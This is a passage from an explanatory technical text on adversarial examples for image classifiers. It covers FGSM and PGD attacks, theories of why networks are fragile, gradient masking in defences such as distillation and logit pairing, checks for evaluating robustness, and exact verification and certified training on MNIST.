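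In the earlier example of a 7, the 7's logit was 3 higher than the 1's. The aligned change more than closes that gap. To do the same, random signs would have to produce a shift more than 21 times the typical size. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, the probability of that is below 1 in $10^{99}$. Someone who tested this classifier with random noise would conclude that it was safe at ε = 0.1.

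On real MNIST images, clipping weakens the effect somewhat. If the slopes are unrelated to the pixel values, about half the pixels can't move in the harmful direction, so the aligned shift falls to about 1.96 and the random shift to about 0.10. The aligned shift is then about 20 times as large as the random one. At the usual budget of 0.3, the aligned shift would be 5.88, still nearly twice the gap.

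Random noise is of little use for testing robustness, and training on it gives little or no protection against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network with a random change of +ε or −ε to each pixel, and another with noise spread evenly between those limits. FGSM fooled them on 86.2% and 90.4% of test images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on FGSM images lowered the rate to 17.9%, but that network was tested only against FGSM.

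This calculation doesn't explain why the slopes of an ordinarily trained network have such a large sum, and researchers disagree about the reason.

### Linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues blame the design of the networks. Designers prefer nearly linear units because they make a network easier to train, but a linear function of many pixels has the weakness calculated above.

Much of Goodfellow et al.'s evidence for the linearity explanation comes from MNIST. As they moved a picture of a 4 along the FGSM direction, the ten logits changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. The errors therefore fill broad regions instead of tiny scattered pockets. Linearity would also explain why different networks make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a one-layer softmax classifier both misclassified an image computed to fool the maxout network,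 they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Carlini and Wagner also support this explanation with their finding that the target's logit rises almost linearly as an image is moved toward an adversarial example.

The 2014 experiments also weaken two rival ideas. An attack on an ensemble of twelve networks still caused errors on 91.1% of images, although averaging should remove most adversarial examples if they come from the quirks of individual networks. A model that also learned what digits look like, which was thought to make it harder to fool, had an error rate of 0.88% on clean images and 97.5% under FGSM.

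A radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly only to inputs near a learned pattern. FGSM made a simple one misclassify 55.4% of images, but the network's average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested several classifiers on 10,000 images of random noise. The maxout network assigned a probability above 0.5 to some digit on 98.35% of them. The RBF network did so on none, but RBF networks generalise poorly.

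But linearity alone doesn't determine how large the slopes are. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues tested the role of dimension by replacing each MNIST pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Doubling the image's width and height gives four times as many pixels, so an L∞ attack would shift the logits four times as far if the slopes stayed the same. But a network could average each block first, which would divide every slope by four and cancel the increase.

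Shafahi and colleagues proved a matching result for L2. When an image's width doubles, its L2 length doubles, and so does the change needed to fool every possible classifier. Ordinary networks didn't achieve this and became much more fragile as the images grew. Adversarially trained networks did, tolerating changes about twice as large each time the width doubled. Having many pixels therefore makes fragility possible, but on MNIST the training method determines how fragile a network is.

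### Features that predict the label but break easily

Ordinary training may keep harmful slopes because they help the network classify. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful but not robust if

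$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0 .$$

On average, such a feature indicates the right class on unmodified images but the wrong class after the worst change within the budget. Ordinary training rewards only correct predictions on unmodified images, so it does not discourage the classifier from using these features.

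To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed training images from CIFAR-10 so that an ordinary network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled each image with that class, so an image that a person would still see as a dog might be labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of the original test images, which kept their true labels, compared with 10% for random guessing.

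In a second version, the new label depended on the true class, so all dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. The visible content was now consistently paired with the wrong answer, yet the new network still reached 43.7% accuracy. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify real photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

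Fragile features don't account for every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Crawford and colleagues compared each attacked network with four others trained the same way from different random starting weights. An adversarial example that hardly affects the other four probably exploits a quirk of the attacked network, which they call a bug. At a budget of 3/255, about 40% of the successful adversarial examples against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were of this kind. At 8/255, the usual budget for that dataset, only 0.2% were. They also deliberately made examples that fooled one network but not the others. New networks trained on those examples did about as well as guessing on the original test set.

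Fragile features may also be less strange than they seem. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that some of these features respond to small patterns entangled with features people recognise.

None of these experiments used MNIST. The closest MNIST evidence is Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression for 3s and 7s, which was accurate on unmodified images but failed almost completely under FGSM. Its weighted sum of pixels is therefore clearly useful and almost certainly not robust at ε = 0.25. They also note that people can't readily see how the most damaging change relates to the shapes of the two digits. This is a single linear model, and the explanation remains plausible but largely untested for deep MNIST networks.

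### A small error rate in many dimensions

Gilmer and colleagues proposed that fragility might follow from the error rate itself. For their spheres, they proved a limit on how far away the errors can be, whatever the classifier. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance $d$ from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$d\approx\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

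where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The errors are farthest away on average when they all lie in one round cap. Even then, in 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts them only about 0.10 away. An error rate of one in a million puts them about 0.21 away, so making the classifier ten thousand times as accurate only doubles the distance. Three different architectures came close to this limit.

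One of the three was simple enough to show how average performance hides the errors. After a rotation of the input to coordinates $z_i$, its decision boundary is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2=1 .$$

The network classifies every point correctly only if every coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between 0.59 and 1. After the network was trained on a million points, most coefficients were outside this range, but it made no errors on 20 million test points. A random point's length is spread across all the axes, so coefficients that are too large cancel out those that are too small. An attacker can avoid this cancellation by moving the point along the axes with the worst coefficients.

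In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started training from perfect coefficients. The average loss kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps. This happened because the training objective was to reduce average loss, and a slight reduction was possible by introducing errors.

Gilmer and colleagues showed that MNIST does not share the geometry of the spheres, where only a lower test error can make a network more robust. They took the direction in which MNIST images vary most and treated the 1% of images farthest along it as errors. The average L2 distance from an image to this error region was 6.59, compared with 1.3 to the nearest error of an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%. The error rate of an MNIST classifier therefore does not force its errors to be as close to the images as they are. The region is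 a mathematical construction, though, and no one has shown that a real classifier could keep its errors that far away.

They also cited the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, with an estimated average distance of 5.0, as evidence that training can move errors farther away without reducing the error rate. Rony and colleagues later reported a bound of 1.69, which makes that network much weaker evidence than it seemed in 2018.

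Shafahi and colleagues proved a more general limit for images whose pixels lie between 0 and 1, but it gives no information about MNIST at the usual L∞ budget of 0.3. At that budget, their theorem guarantees that at least a fraction $1-0.30\,U$ of a class is misclassified or has an adversarial example, where $U$ is the highest density of the class relative to images spread evenly over all possible pixel values. The guarantee is empty once $U$ exceeds about 3.3, and $U$ is far larger for MNIST because its digits are so similar to one another. The book *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that the geometry of high-dimensional spheres probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

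### Too little data

A network might also need more examples to become robust than to become accurate. Gilmer and colleagues cite a proof by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) that greater robustness requires more data. Gilmer and colleagues' own results are consistent with this, since the simple network that made errors when trained on a million points learned a perfect boundary from 50 million.

The amount of data needed depends on the method. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect and robust classifier for the same spheres that needs only a modest amount of data. The classifier links any two points that are closer than a chosen threshold. In high dimensions, almost all pairs of points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, and pairs on the outer sphere are farther apart. With a suitable threshold, the inner points form one connected group and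 the outer points stay isolated, even if a point is changed slightly.

A shortage of data can't be the main reason accuracy collapses under attack on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues used the same handwritten digits for their ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and only the ordinary network's accuracy collapsed. More digits might still help with the errors that remain after adversarial training.

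### Whether a better test score helps

Larger networks usually have higher clean accuracy, and Mądry and colleagues tested whether size alone also makes them more robust. They repeatedly doubled the size of a small MNIST network while keeping ordinary training. The larger networks resisted one-step attacks better, especially at small budgets. For CIFAR-10, the paper gives results for two ordinarily trained networks at a budget of 8/255:

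| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ten times as wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |

The wider network did better on all three measures, but PGD still defeated it on more than 96% of images.

A network just large enough to be accurate may be too small to become robust, even when it is trained against attacks. The smallest MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, could learn to classify unmodified digits. When they trained it against PGD, it gave the same answer for every image.

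More recently, Crawford and colleagues showed how weakly clean and robust accuracy can be linked. They trained four CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and attacked each with 100 steps of targeted PGD. They trained two of the networks on images rebuilt with a method from Ilyas and colleagues, which alters an unrelated picture until it produces nearly the same activity as the original in the last hidden layer of an existing network.

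| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 3/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with the adversarially trained network | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with the ordinary network | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The most accurate network had the lowest robust accuracy at 8/255. The two networks in the middle differed by 3.3 points in clean accuracy, but by 41 points under attack at the smaller budget and nearly 60 at the larger one. Four networks on one dataset can't establish a general trend, but they show that clean accuracy can be a very poor guide to robustness.

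Adversarial training can raise or lower clean accuracy. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on FGSM images lowered a maxout network's clean error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD training raised the clean error rate in their experiments from 0.8% to 1.2%.

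## What a failed attack shows

An attack fails on an image either because no change within the budget makes the classifier misclassify it, or because such a change exists and the attack didn't find it. Both cases count as correct answers, so a defence can raise its score by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder to find. Many published defences only made adversarial examples harder to find, and better attacks later broke those defences.

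### Gradient masking

FGSM, PGD and CW all follow gradients, so they can fail if the gradients vanish or point the wrong way, which is called gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds a pixel before passing it to the network. The correct digit's logit then leads by 2 as long as the pixel rises by less than 0.1, and trails by 1 if it rises further. The gradient is zero on both sides of the jump. A gradient attack that starts from the original pixel never moves, even if it's allowed to change the pixel by up to 0.3, but a random change between −0.3 and 0.3 succeeds one time in three.

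*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways the design of a defence can mask gradients. Rounding and similar operations leave the gradient missing or wrong. Randomly changing the image or the network makes the gradient from one draw a poor guide to the next. Very long chains of computation make gradients shrink towards zero or become extremely large. Training can also produce masking that nobody designed into the network.

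Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness but offered no proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The claims for the other two held up. Both used forms of adversarial training, and one was the method of Mądry and colleagues.

### Defensive distillation

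Papernot and colleagues published defensive distillation in 2016. It uses a softmax with an extra constant, the temperature $T$:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A high temperature brings the ten probabilities closer together. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for every training image. A picture of a 7 might get 80% for the 7 and 20% for the 1.
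3. Train a second network of the same shape on these probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network to classify new images, with the temperature set to 1.

Defensive distillation appeared to reduce the success rate of existing attacks from about 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner traced most of this effect to the change in softmax temperature after training. During training, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times as large. When the division is removed, the logits stay large. They found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

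The earlier picture of a 7 had logits of 6 for the 7, 3 for the 1 and 0 for the other digits. Multiplying them by 100 gives 600, 300 and 0. The probability of the 1 becomes about $e^{-300}$, or $10^{-130}$. The 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use can't represent positive values below about $10^{-45}$, so this probability rounds to exactly 0 and that of the 7 to exactly 1. The slope of the cross-entropy loss is then 0 for all ten logits and therefore for every pixel, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

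Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so if distillation did only that, the network would have the same adversarial examples as before.

The CW attack uses differences between logits, which don't round to zero. It succeeded on every image in all three norms. The table gives the mean size of its changes to MNIST images.

| Norm and target digit | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
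|---|---|---|
| L2, easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 |
| L2, random | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| L2, hardest | 2.60 | 2.9 |
| L∞, easiest | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| L∞, random | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| L∞, hardest | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Distillation didn't prevent any errors, but it did make the changes larger. They were between 8% and 25% larger on the distilled network, and on CIFAR-10 the L2 changes roughly doubled, from 0.17 to 0.36 for the easiest target.

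Higher temperatures made JSMA, an older L0 attack, fail more often without making the network more robust. In the original results, the attack success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100, which looked like strong evidence for the defence. Carlini and Wagner saw the same decline when they repeated the test with JSMA. With their own L2 attack, they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the mean distance to an adversarial example.

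Different attacks also failed for different reasons. A version of JSMA that uses logits avoids vanishing gradients, but it treats all changes in the logits as equally important, even for digits whose probability is practically zero. The larger logits made this flaw worse. Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax restores the gradients, but FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

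### Networks trained on one-step attacks

Adversarial training can also mask gradients if the attack used in training is too weak. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images with a budget of 8/255 and tested it at the same budget:

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 90.3% |
| FGSM, using the network's own gradients | 95.1% |
| FGSM, using the gradients of an ordinary network | 53.7% |
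| PGD, 7 steps | 0.0% |

The network did better on FGSM images than on unmodified ones. This can result from the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described, or from a change in the shape of the loss. FGSM training lowers the loss at only one point for each image, the corner of the ball that the gradient points to. The network can do this by becoming robust throughout the ball, or by reshaping the loss so that the gradient points to a corner where the loss is low. For example, if increasing a pixel by δ changes the loss by $\delta-4\delta^2$, the slope at δ = 0 is 1, so FGSM with a budget of 0.3 takes the full step and lowers the loss by 0.06. A step of 0.125 would have raised it by 0.0625.

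The third row of the table would have revealed the problem even without PGD. FGSM images computed on a different, undefended network did far more damage than those computed from the defended network's own gradients, so those gradients must have been misleading.

*Fast is better than free* (2020) presents a version of one-step training that can work better. It starts from a random point in the ball and takes a step of 1.25ε. The paper's evaluation used PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, which would have exposed the failure in the table above.

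### Logit pairing on MNIST

PGD can also be misleading if its settings don't suit the network. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed training networks to give similar logits to paired images. Adversarial logit pairing matches each image with its attacked version, while clean logit pairing uses pairs of unmodified images. A related method, logit squeezing, penalises large logits. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing don't need attacked images, so they take much less computation than adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues found clean logit pairing competitive with adversarial training on two datasets.

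In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues retrained these networks on MNIST and attacked 1,000 test images with an L∞ budget of 0.3. They first ran PGD with the usual 40 steps of 0.01, then with 200 steps of about 0.2, and finally restarted the longer attack 10,000 times. They also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients by making small random changes to the image and observing the network's outputs.

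| Training | PGD, usual settings | SPSA | PGD, 200 large steps | The same, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 44.8% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 54.1% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial | 95.2% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 88.9% |

Under the attack's usual settings, logit squeezing appeared to have a robust accuracy of 70.6%, but changes to the attack showed that the true figure is at most 5.0%. The same changes lowered the adversarially trained network's score by only 7.2 points.

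Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that these methods can create many local maxima. An attack that takes small steps easily gets stuck on the nearest one. Steps of 0.2, two-thirds of the budget, can jump from one to another.

Restarts helped because, for some images, only a few starting points led to an error. If one start in 1,000 succeeds, 50 runs have about a 5% chance of finding an adversarial example, and 10,000 runs have a chance above 99.99%. Mądry and colleagues had found that 100,000 runs per image ended at very similar losses, but they had tested only ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The logit pairing results show that some other networks behave differently.

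Adversarial logit pairing held up much better on MNIST, but it beat adversarial training by less than one percentage point on 1,000 images. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the small gains they found with this method are real robustness or another effect of a distorted loss. The method's best-known result was on ImageNet, where Kannan and colleagues reported that it raised accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. Engstrom and colleagues later reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet model trained with the method to 0.6%.

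### Checks on the attack

Simple tests can detect these failures. Athalye and colleagues listed several warning signs, which Carlini and colleagues combined with other advice in a 2019 checklist. Most of the tests compare two attacks when we know in advance which should be stronger. If the other does better, at least one attack isn't working properly.

If an attack can change an image without limit, accuracy must fall to 0%, because the attacker can replace a picture of a 7 with a picture of a 1. If the classifier still labels some images correctly, the attack is faulty. The L∞ version of CW failed this check in the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues.

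The same reasoning limits robustness at finite budgets. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every MNIST image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image one label, which is correct for only one of the ten digits. Mądry and colleagues used this argument to dispute the 70% accuracy that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) reported under FGSM at a budget of 0.7. In L2, half of all MNIST digits are less than 9 away from an image with a different label, so a median adversarial distance above 9 is impossible.

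Increasing the budget gradually helps check an attack, because accuracy should never rise as the budget grows. It can rise under FGSM, which always uses the full budget and may skip a smaller change that would cause an error. A plot of accuracy against budget also shows whether the tested budget lies just before a steep drop.

An iterative attack should find more errors than a one-step attack on the same network, because it can recompute the gradient. If it finds fewer, it has probably got stuck at a local maximum. Plotting the loss at each step will usually show this, and a smaller step size may help.

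An attacker with white-box access can also run any black-box attack, so an attack that uses gradients should do at least as well as one that doesn't. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing them image by image, since two attacks with the same average success rate may fail on different images. They also suggest trying adversarial images computed on a similar undefended network, as well as random noise. Random search is the weakest of these attacks, so if it finds an error that PGD missed, PGD needs improvement.

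One way to check whether a failed attack ran for long enough is to double the number of steps. If accuracy drops, the attack had not finished. A few hundred steps are often enough for a white-box attack, but some defences have required a million. Carlini and colleagues see no realistic situation in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

One check is to run the attack on a version of the network without the defence, where it should succeed easily. If it doesn't, its failure on the defended version is little evidence that the defence works.

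Failing one of these checks doesn't always mean that a defence is worthless. In tests by Mosbach and colleagues, SPSA beat PGD at its usual settings on every defended network, including the adversarially trained one. Changing the PGD settings lowered that network's accuracy under PGD from 95.2% to 92.7%, slightly below the 92.9% under SPSA, so it had failed the check mainly because the PGD settings were poor. The public MNIST challenge network fails the same check, because Square Attack did better than PGD, but most of its robust accuracy has held up for years.

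Passing every check doesn't prove a defence works either. Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it mechanically. Some ineffective defences would probably pass every check, and some of the strongest known defences don't meet every recommendation.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Researchers developed the standard attacks and their settings on existing networks, so there is little reason to expect these attacks to work well on a new design. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider adaptive attacks the most important part of an evaluation. An adaptive attacker knows the whole defence, works out why existing attacks might fail on it, and changes the attack accordingly.

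Athalye and colleagues developed one such method for defences that contain steps without useful gradients. The attack runs the real defence to compute the network's answer, but replaces the step with a smooth function to compute the gradient. If the step rounds each pixel, the attack can treat the rounded pixel as equal to the original, with a slope of 1. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations, but it can now use the gradients to choose how to change the image.

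Athalye and colleagues used this method on thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, the defence appeared to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031. In the original evaluation, a black-box attack using images computed on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, which should have raised doubts because the white-box attack had done worse. When they replaced the encoding's sudden steps with ramps to compute the gradient, accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 47%. The encoding had made the network less robust, because the designers had to train against a weaker attack.

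Against defences that use randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over several random draws. Ten draws per step were enough to defeat a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. Its designers had tested it only against single-step gradient attacks that used one draw each.

One of the seven masked defences, Defense-GAN, was tested on MNIST. It uses a second network, the generator, which produces realistic digits. The defence searches for an image that the generator can produce and that is similar to the input, then classifies that image instead. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. A perfect search would return these unchanged, and the classifier would get them wrong. The real search is imperfect and often alters them, which happens to spoil the attack. A second attack succeeded on only 45% of images, leaving an accuracy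 of 55%. The first attack showed that the defence's basic idea had failed, which the 55% score alone would not have shown.

Adaptive attacks take a lot of work. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as evaluating them. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that researchers published only one re-evaluation for every ten papers proposing defences.

### How close CW comes to the true minimum

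At least for small networks, researchers can prove how close the nearest adversarial example is instead of searching for better attacks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex, a program that can determine whether any image within a given distance of the original receives a chosen wrong label. They started with an adversarial example from the CW attack, checked whether a closer one existed, and used binary search to find the smallest possible distance to within 0.001.

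The calculation is so slow that the experiment used a tiny network, with three layers of 24 units and about 97% accuracy on MNIST. It covered ten test images with all nine wrong labels for each, making 90 cases, and was repeated on an adversarially trained version of the network.

| Network | L∞ cases finished | Mean CW distance | Mean true minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
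| Adversarially trained | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

On both networks, the true minimum distance was on average about 12% below the CW distance. The sample may not be representative, because the program ran out of time on more than half the cases for the ordinary network. The cases it finished had smaller CW distances than the full set, which averaged 0.063.

Some errors were much larger than the average. In many cases, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the distance CW found, because gradient descent had moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled in a worse local minimum. Random steps before the attack didn't help much, but a small step towards the nearest adversarial example did. An attacker doesn't know that direction, so restarting the attack may not fix these errors.

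Carlini, Katz and colleagues think these results support the conjecture that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary. The average supports it, but the individual gaps are harder to reconcile with it, especially on such a simple network.

An error in the distance affects the robust-accuracy score only for images whose true minimum distance is near the budget. Suppose the true minimum is always 12% below the distance found. A test at 0.3 then wrongly counts an image as robust if its true minimum is between 0.264 and 0.3. The effect on the score depends on how many images fall in that range.

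The experiment also provided the first proof that adversarial training makes a network more robust. Across the 35 cases the program finished on both networks, training raised the average minimum distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can change these figures by more than the 0.001 tolerance. But in seven of the 35 cases, the adversarially trained network was less robust, with a minimum about 13% smaller on average.

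### Calculating robust accuracy exactly

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) made exact calculation fast enough to run on the whole MNIST test set. Its method works for networks built from linear operations and rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU with input $v$ outputs $y=\max(v,0)$.

If $v$ must lie between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, four inequalities and one yes-or-no variable $a$ describe the unit exactly:

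$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge v,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le v-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

With $a=0$, the first and third inequalities force $y$ to be 0. With $a=1$, the second and fourth force it to equal $v$. The budget is also a set of linear inequalities, one pair for each pixel. A solver can then search within the budget for an image to which the network gives a larger logit for some wrong digit than for the correct one. Finding such an image shows that the original isn't robust, while a proof that none exists is a certificate that the original is robust within that budget.

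The yes-or-no variables make the problem hard, because $n$ of them have $2^n$ combinations. Most units don't need one, because their input stays positive or stays negative for every image within the budget. Such a unit is linear over those images. In a small convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained for provable robustness at a budget of 0.1, an average of 121 units per image needed a variable, and the solver took 3.5 seconds. In a PGD-trained network of the same design, 546 units needed one, and the solver took 136 seconds.

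With the small design, Tjeng and colleagues settled every test image at four budgets, using a separately trained network for each. Expressed as robust accuracy, their results were:

| Budget | Upper bound from PGD | Exact value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 points |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 points |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 points |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 points |

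PGD estimated robustness well at a perturbation budget of 0.1 but missed many adversarial examples at 0.4. It was most likely to miss one when the smallest change that caused a misclassification was close to the budget. None of these networks was designed to mask gradients, so PGD can overestimate robustness even when the defence has no obvious fault.

### One network between an attack and a certificate

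Tjeng and colleagues also tested a larger network at the usual budget of 0.3. It had been through the same kind of training for provable robustness and had a clean accuracy of 88.84%. Three methods give the following counts for the 10,000 test images:

| Method | Proved robust | Proved not robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | – | 1,970 | 8,030 |
| Older certificate | 5,802 | – | 4,198 |
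| Exact solver with a time limit | 7,581 | 2,412 | 7 |

PGD alone shows that robust accuracy is at most 80.30%. The older certificate, which uses a faster but looser calculation, shows that it is at least 58.02%. The gap of 22.28 points represents 2,228 images on which both the attack and the proof failed.

The exact solver narrowed the range to 75.81–75.88%. It found adversarial examples for 442 of the 2,228 uncertain images and proved at least 1,779 robust. The certificate's bound had therefore been much further from the true value than the attack's.

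PGD's error of 4.4 points means that it missed about a third of the correctly classified images for which the solver found an adversarial example. The solver found 1,296 such images, and PGD found 854. The network misclassified another 1,116 images before any attack, and these also count as not robust.

### Certified training

A faster certificate can be loose because it ignores how the values of different units depend on each other. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, calculates lower and upper bounds for each unit separately. Suppose a pixel can vary from 0.2 to 0.8, two units $a$ and $b$ both copy it, and the correct digit's lead is $0.5+a-b$. The lead is always 0.5 because $a$ and $b$ are equal, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and gives a range from −0.1 to 1.1. Since that range includes negative leads, the method can't rule out an error, although none is possible.

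Certified training makes such calculations part of the training objective. It minimises a calculated upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss that an attack finds. Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates this bound with interval arithmetic, which encourages weights that keep the intervals narrow. Newer methods such as SABR and MTL-IBP build on IBP.

*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training, gives these results for MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.1:

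| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.47% | about 0% | 98.97% |
| IBP | 98.87% | 98.26% | 98.27% |
| SABR | 99.08% | 98.40% | 98.47% |

For SABR, the certificate and the attack differ by only 0.07 points, or seven images. The network's robust accuracy is therefore known almost exactly.

The zero for PGD training means only that the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. A failed proof, like a failed attack, doesn't settle whether an image is robust. The network may be more robust than the one trained with SABR, as its accuracy under attack suggests, or it may have many adversarial examples that the attack missed. Tjeng and colleagues certified 92.79% of images for a small PGD-trained convolutional network at the same perturbation budget. They also found that at most 95.79% were robust,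 slightly below the network's 95.90% accuracy under PGD attack.

Certified training may have a clearer advantage at larger budgets. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reviews earlier studies in which it withstood attacks on MNIST better than multi-step adversarial training did when the budget was large. In one of those studies, IBP was better at every budget from 0.1 to 0.4, which contradicts the *CTBENCH* figures at 0.1. The paper notes that some comparisons used different training schedules and a weak version of adversarial training, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

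Ranking training methods by a single certified score can also mislead, because most can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) therefore trains networks with many settings of each method and compares the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. On one benchmark, plain IBP was among the best methods when clean accuracy mattered most, while SABR and MTL-IBP were better when certified accuracy did.

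Even a perfect certificate applies only to the images, norm and budget that the verifier checked. Carlini and colleagues point out that certifying the test images proves nothing about a new digit. The certificate also relies on the assumption that every image within the budget still shows the original digit, which the verifier cannot check.

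## What a robust MNIST classifier has learned

Adversarial training raises an MNIST network's accuracy under PGD from near zero to about 90% at an L∞ budget of 0.3. Later attacks on the public challenge network have lowered that figure by less than two points, so the robustness at this budget appears to be real. Much of it, however, comes from the fact that most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, which lets a network cancel most of an L∞ change by treating every faint pixel as blank. This helps little against changes in other norms, or on photographs.

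### What a threshold removes

Suppose a classifier first rounds each pixel to 0 if it is below 0.5 and to 1 otherwise. An attack with a budget of 0.3 can raise a blank pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a full-ink pixel to no less than 0.7, so rounding returns both to their original values.

The grey pixels at the edges of strokes are the weak point, because the attacker can choose whether any pixel between 0.2 and 0.8 rounds to 0 or 1. A pixel at 0.4, for example, can take any value from 0.1 to 0.7. If an image has $k$ such grey pixels, the attacker can produce $2^k$ different rounded images, and the classifier has to label all of them correctly. Rounding stops working altogether at a budget just above 0.5, where the attacker can push every pixel across the threshold.

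### Three filters out of 32

PGD training produces something similar without being told to. Mądry and colleagues inspected an ordinary MNIST network and the two adversarially trained networks from their challenge, which differed from each other only in their random starting weights. The first layer of each network has 32 filters. The adversarially trained networks used only three of these, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. A filter normally combines neighbouring pixels, but a filter with one weight just rescales the image. With the bias and the ReLU that follow, its output for a pixel $x$ is

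$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)=\max(\alpha x-\beta,\,0).$$

The output is zero until $x$ exceeds $\beta/\alpha$, so an attacker can't affect it through a pixel for which $x+\varepsilon\le\beta/\alpha$.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give approximate constants for the challenge's secret network. Two of its filters switch on at 0.3, which is exactly the training budget, and the other at 0.7. Their outputs at several pixel values are:

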